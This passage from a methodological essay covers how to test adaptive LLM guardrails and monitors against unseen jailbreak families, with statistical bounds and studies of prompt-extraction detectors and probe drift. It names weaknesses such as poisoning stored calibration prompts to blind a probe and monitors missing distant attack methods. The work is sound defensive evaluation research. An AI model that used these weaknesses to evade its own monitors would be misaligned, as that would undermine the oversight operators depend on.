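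The frozen copies are also suitable targets for attackers who respond to the defense, since a fixed set of sealed prompts can't do so.

### Measure the speed of adaptation separately

A frozen test measures what a guardrail has learned, but not how quickly it could learn something else. To measure learning speed, the tester lets a fresh copy of the final version learn from part of one sealed attack family.

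Suppose each sealed family has 70 attacks. The tester reserves 50 for scoring and gives the copy the other 20, mixed with harmless traffic. After 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 attacks, the tester freezes the copy and scores it on the reserved 50 and on harmless prompts in the same format. The tester uses a fresh copy for each family so that learning from one can't affect the result for the next. The frozen test has already provided the starting point of each learning curve.

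A report should give both results because guardrails can rank differently on each. Suppose guardrail A blocks 70% of attacks in any new family and never improves, while guardrail B blocks 30% of the first five attacks and 95% of the rest. If attackers send only five attacks per family, A lets through an average of 1.5 and B lets through 3.5. If they send 100, A lets through 30 and B about 8. An operator who faces long campaigns would therefore prefer B, unless even one successful attack would be a serious problem.

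Harmless prompts in the same format matter most in this test. Akhi added just 24 examples of two missing attack types to the training data, and accuracy on a test of those types rose from 66.7% to 96.5%. This looks like very fast learning. But Akhi also tested prompts in formats that appeared nowhere in the dataset, half of them harmless:

| Encoded prompts in new formats | Before the 24 examples | After |
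|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught | 23.3% | 96.0% |
| Harmless prompts let through | 92.0% | 9.3% |

The classifier had mostly learned to flag encoded text, because its training data had no harmless examples in those formats. A frozen test can be misleading in the same way. Two published detectors caught at least 98% of these encoded attacks, but one let through only 12% of the harmless encoded prompts and the other let through none.

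### How much can a perfect score prove?

If a guardrail misses a share p of attacks, the chance that it misses none of n independent attacks is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still plausible at 95% confidence makes this chance 5%, so the upper bound is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is close to 3/n when n is large. The same formula applies to families, if n is the number of families and p is the share of new families on which the guardrail would fail.

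| Independent tests, with no failures | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

A guardrail that misses none of 50 attacks could therefore have a true miss rate of nearly 6%. If it passes on all ten sealed families, it could still fail on up to about 26% of new ones. One failure among the ten would raise that bound to 39%.

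These bounds are needed because the usual formula for the typical error, √(p(1 − p)/n), gives zero when there are no misses. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn about this and show that the usual error bars are too narrow for small tests in general. One method they recommend assumes that every failure rate was equally likely before the test. For ten families, it gives a bound of 24% instead of 26%, so the choice between valid methods matters little here.

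### Why families are the unit

If a guardrail blocks all 500 attacks in a test, with 50 from each of ten families, the upper bound on its miss rate is 0.6% for further attacks from those families in the same proportions. The guardrail could still fail on a quarter of new families, because the test samples only ten families, and adding 5,000 more role-play prompts would not measure how well it handles ciphers.

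A guardrail's results can vary a lot between attack families. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested one guardrail against two kinds of automated attack. The guardrail let through 3% of attempts by a genetic search, which repeatedly alters and recombines prompts, and about 19% of attempts by a search guided by a language model. The genetic search tried a median of 720 candidate prompts per request and the other attack only 24, so the second attack didn't do better by trying more prompts. Testing with only the genetic search would have made the guardrail look much stronger than it was.

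*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how much more scores vary when test problems come from few families, using mathematics problems generated from templates. The standard deviation of scores on 100 problems was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. Error bars that treated the problems as independent contained the true score only about half the time, instead of the intended 95%.

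The formula given earlier for correlated judges also converts n prompts, with m in each family, into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ measures how similar results are within a family, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 for variants of a mathematics template and 0.037 for programming tasks from the same software project. At the first value, 500 attacks from ten families provide about as much information as 13 independent attacks, and at the second, about as much as 178. The value of ρ for attack families could fall anywhere between these two estimates. Testers can estimate it from earlier results, which Qiu found more reliable than estimating it from a test with very few sources.

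If collecting prompts were the only work involved, 50 families with ten attacks each would support a claim about new families better than ten families with 50 each. With a perfect score, the upper bound on the share of failing families would be 6% instead of 26%. But ten attacks are too few to measure performance on any one family well, since a guardrail that misses a quarter of a family's attacks would still stop all ten about 6% of the time.

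Leaving out families doesn't always reduce the score. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a detector for attempts to extract an application's hidden instructions. When each of four attack families was left out in turn, the detector caught 99.98% of attacks from the missing family on average, with no false positives. Even if these four were a random sample of such families, the detector could still fail on up to 53% of new families.

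All these bounds assume that the tested attack families are a random sample of future ones. Public attacks are easier to collect than secret ones, so they are overrepresented in the tests, and the real uncertainty is larger than the formula gives.

### Two designs that come close

In July 2026, a developer of the open guardrail HaloGuard posted a proposal on Manifund, a website for funding projects. The proposed experiment has no results yet. Reviewers would write a "threat card" describing the weakness behind each group of new attacks, and the guardrail would train on examples generated from the cards instead of on the attacks. The developer would compare this guardrail with an unchanged one, one trained directly on the attacks, and one trained on paraphrases of them.

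Much of the plan matches the protocol above. It has separate sets for training, calibration, older attacks, harmless borderline prompts and unseen attacks, and it would record each item's source and whether it had been used for training. The tests would include new attacks from known groups, unfamiliar techniques and families absent from training. The developer would reject any run with signs of contamination, whatever its score. The plan also sets its success criteria in advance. Attack success must fall by at least 30% compared with the unchanged guardrail, false positives may rise by at most one percentage point, and recall on older attacks may drop by at most two.

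The proposal doesn't say how many families or prompts the tests would contain, and these criteria need large sets. If two versions are equally good and disagree on 4% of harmless prompts, it would take about 1,100 harmless prompts to reduce the one-sided margin of error to one percentage point. The proposal also has no separate set for the final report, so choosing among several model sizes and update cycles could inflate the published score. It doesn't include a learning curve to show how many examples of a new attack the guardrail needs.

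In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (October 2026), Qian, Cui and colleagues tested whether a monitor can notice that a run of attacks comes from a method it has never seen. Their monitors compare the main model's internal activity with records from each known method and raise an alarm when no known method fits. The researchers used eleven attack methods and left out one at a time. They set every alarm threshold using only the known methods, then froze the settings before testing the one left out.

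A monitor that used only recent prompts detected 46% of switches to an unseen method, and one that used the whole history detected 65%. The study covered 330 combinations of method, model, dataset and random seed, but Qian and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals by resampling the eleven methods. The first monitor's interval runs from 34% to 63%. Treating the 330 combinations as independent trials would have given an interval of about 40% to 51%, which is much too narrow for a claim about new methods.

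They also found that an unseen method was much easier to notice when it was far from every known one, with a correlation of 0.98 across the eleven methods. A guardrail may do the opposite, blocking close variants and missing distant ones. A sealed set should therefore include both close and distant families, and the report should show their scores separately.

This study is a good example of how to split data and calculate uncertainty, but it tests only one part of an adaptive guardrail. The monitors didn't learn from the new method after detecting it. Their streams also contained only attacks, so the false alarm rates don't measure how often the monitors would raise an alarm on ordinary traffic.

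### When does a score expire?

A frozen score describes one version of the guardrail in front of one version of the main model. It can become wrong when either changes, even if the attacks stay the same.

Shire and Kim tested this with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They set each probe's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model underneath and left the probe unchanged. In 11 of 18 comparisons, the false positive rate at least doubled or fell by at least half. Here are the largest rise and the one large fall:

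| Model update | Measure | Before | After | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base model to chat model | False positive rate | 1.01% | 15.12% | 91.7% | 91.1% |
| Mistral 7B chat model, version 0.1 to 0.2 | Attacks caught | 73.8% | 36.5% | 97.8% | 97.3% |

AUROC barely changed because the probes still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones about as well as before, but all the scores had shifted relative to the threshold. A company that rechecked only AUROC would have missed both failures.

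Resetting the threshold with stored harmless prompts brought the false positive rate back to its target without any new labels, but it didn't always restore detection. After the first update in the table, the reset probe caught about 35% of attacks, down from 40% before it. The stored prompts also need protection, because when ten of 1,000 were replaced with carefully chosen harmful prompts, the reset probe caught less than 2% of attacks.

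Guardrails such as MAAG, which also read the main model's internal activity, could fail in the same way. A guardrail that reads only text will give the same verdicts after the main model changes, but the attack success rate may still change because the new model refuses different requests. If the guardrail learns from the model's harmful answers, what it learns from then on will also change.

After each model update, an operator should at least rerun the stored harmless prompts and a set of known attacks at the threshold actually in use. If the results have changed, the old score no longer applies. After each guardrail update, the operator should also retest on unfamiliar attack families, because learning one family can weaken protection against another. A score on sealed families no longer measures first-contact performance once developers can train on those families, for example after someone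 publishes them.

### What a report should contain

- The claim, the exact versions of the guardrail and the main model, and the date of the frozen copy.
- The definition of a family, the number of families and prompts in each set, and the method for removing near-duplicates.
- What the guardrail learned from, including the delay and accuracy of its feedback.
- The stream average, with the length of the stream and the number of attacks that got through.
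- Frozen scores from before and after the stream, for known and sealed families separately.
- A learning curve for each sealed family.
- False positive rates on everyday prompts and on harmless prompts in the attack formats, for every score above.
- Confidence intervals that treat families as the unit wherever the claim is about new families.
- How many versions the developers scored on each set, and which changes would make the result out of date.

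### Costs and objections

Few attack families are new, since most public jailbreaks reuse older ideas. Many guardrails also start from language models whose training data may describe those ideas. *Escalate or Close* points out that leaving a family out of later training doesn't guarantee that it's new to such a model, because providers don't fully document the original training data. The first and last frozen copies of the guardrail start with the same background knowledge, so the difference between their scores shows what learning from the stream added, even if neither is a true first-contact score.

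Testers with few attack families can leave out each one in turn, repeat the whole learning process without it, and test the resulting guardrail on it. This uses every family both for learning and for testing. But ten families require ten complete runs, which Fomin notes could be prohibitive for guardrails that are expensive to train. The result also describes the learning method in general, because each run produces a different guardrail and none of them is the one the company ships.

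Another objection is that sealed test data gets old. A set kept sealed for a year may no longer resemble current attacks. One answer is to freeze a copy of the guardrail today and score it on attack families that appear over the next few months. The result arrives late and describes a version that the company has probably replaced, but it is still useful evidence about whether the company's training method prepares guardrails for new attacks.

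Running the tests takes little computing. In the example, the learning curves need five scoring rounds for each of ten families. With 50 attacks and 50 harmless prompts per round, that makes 5,000 verdicts. Finding new families, checking labels and keeping the sets separate takes much more human work than running the tests. The Manifund proposal requests $169,400 for nine months, including $40,000 for computing and other technical costs. Most of the rest is for people.

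A small company could run a reduced version of the test, comparing a copy of the guardrail frozen before the stream with one frozen after it, on new prompts from known families and harmless prompts in the same formats. This would show how well the guardrail handles known families. Adding five sealed families could reveal a serious weakness, but even a perfect result on them would not rule out failure on 45% of new families.
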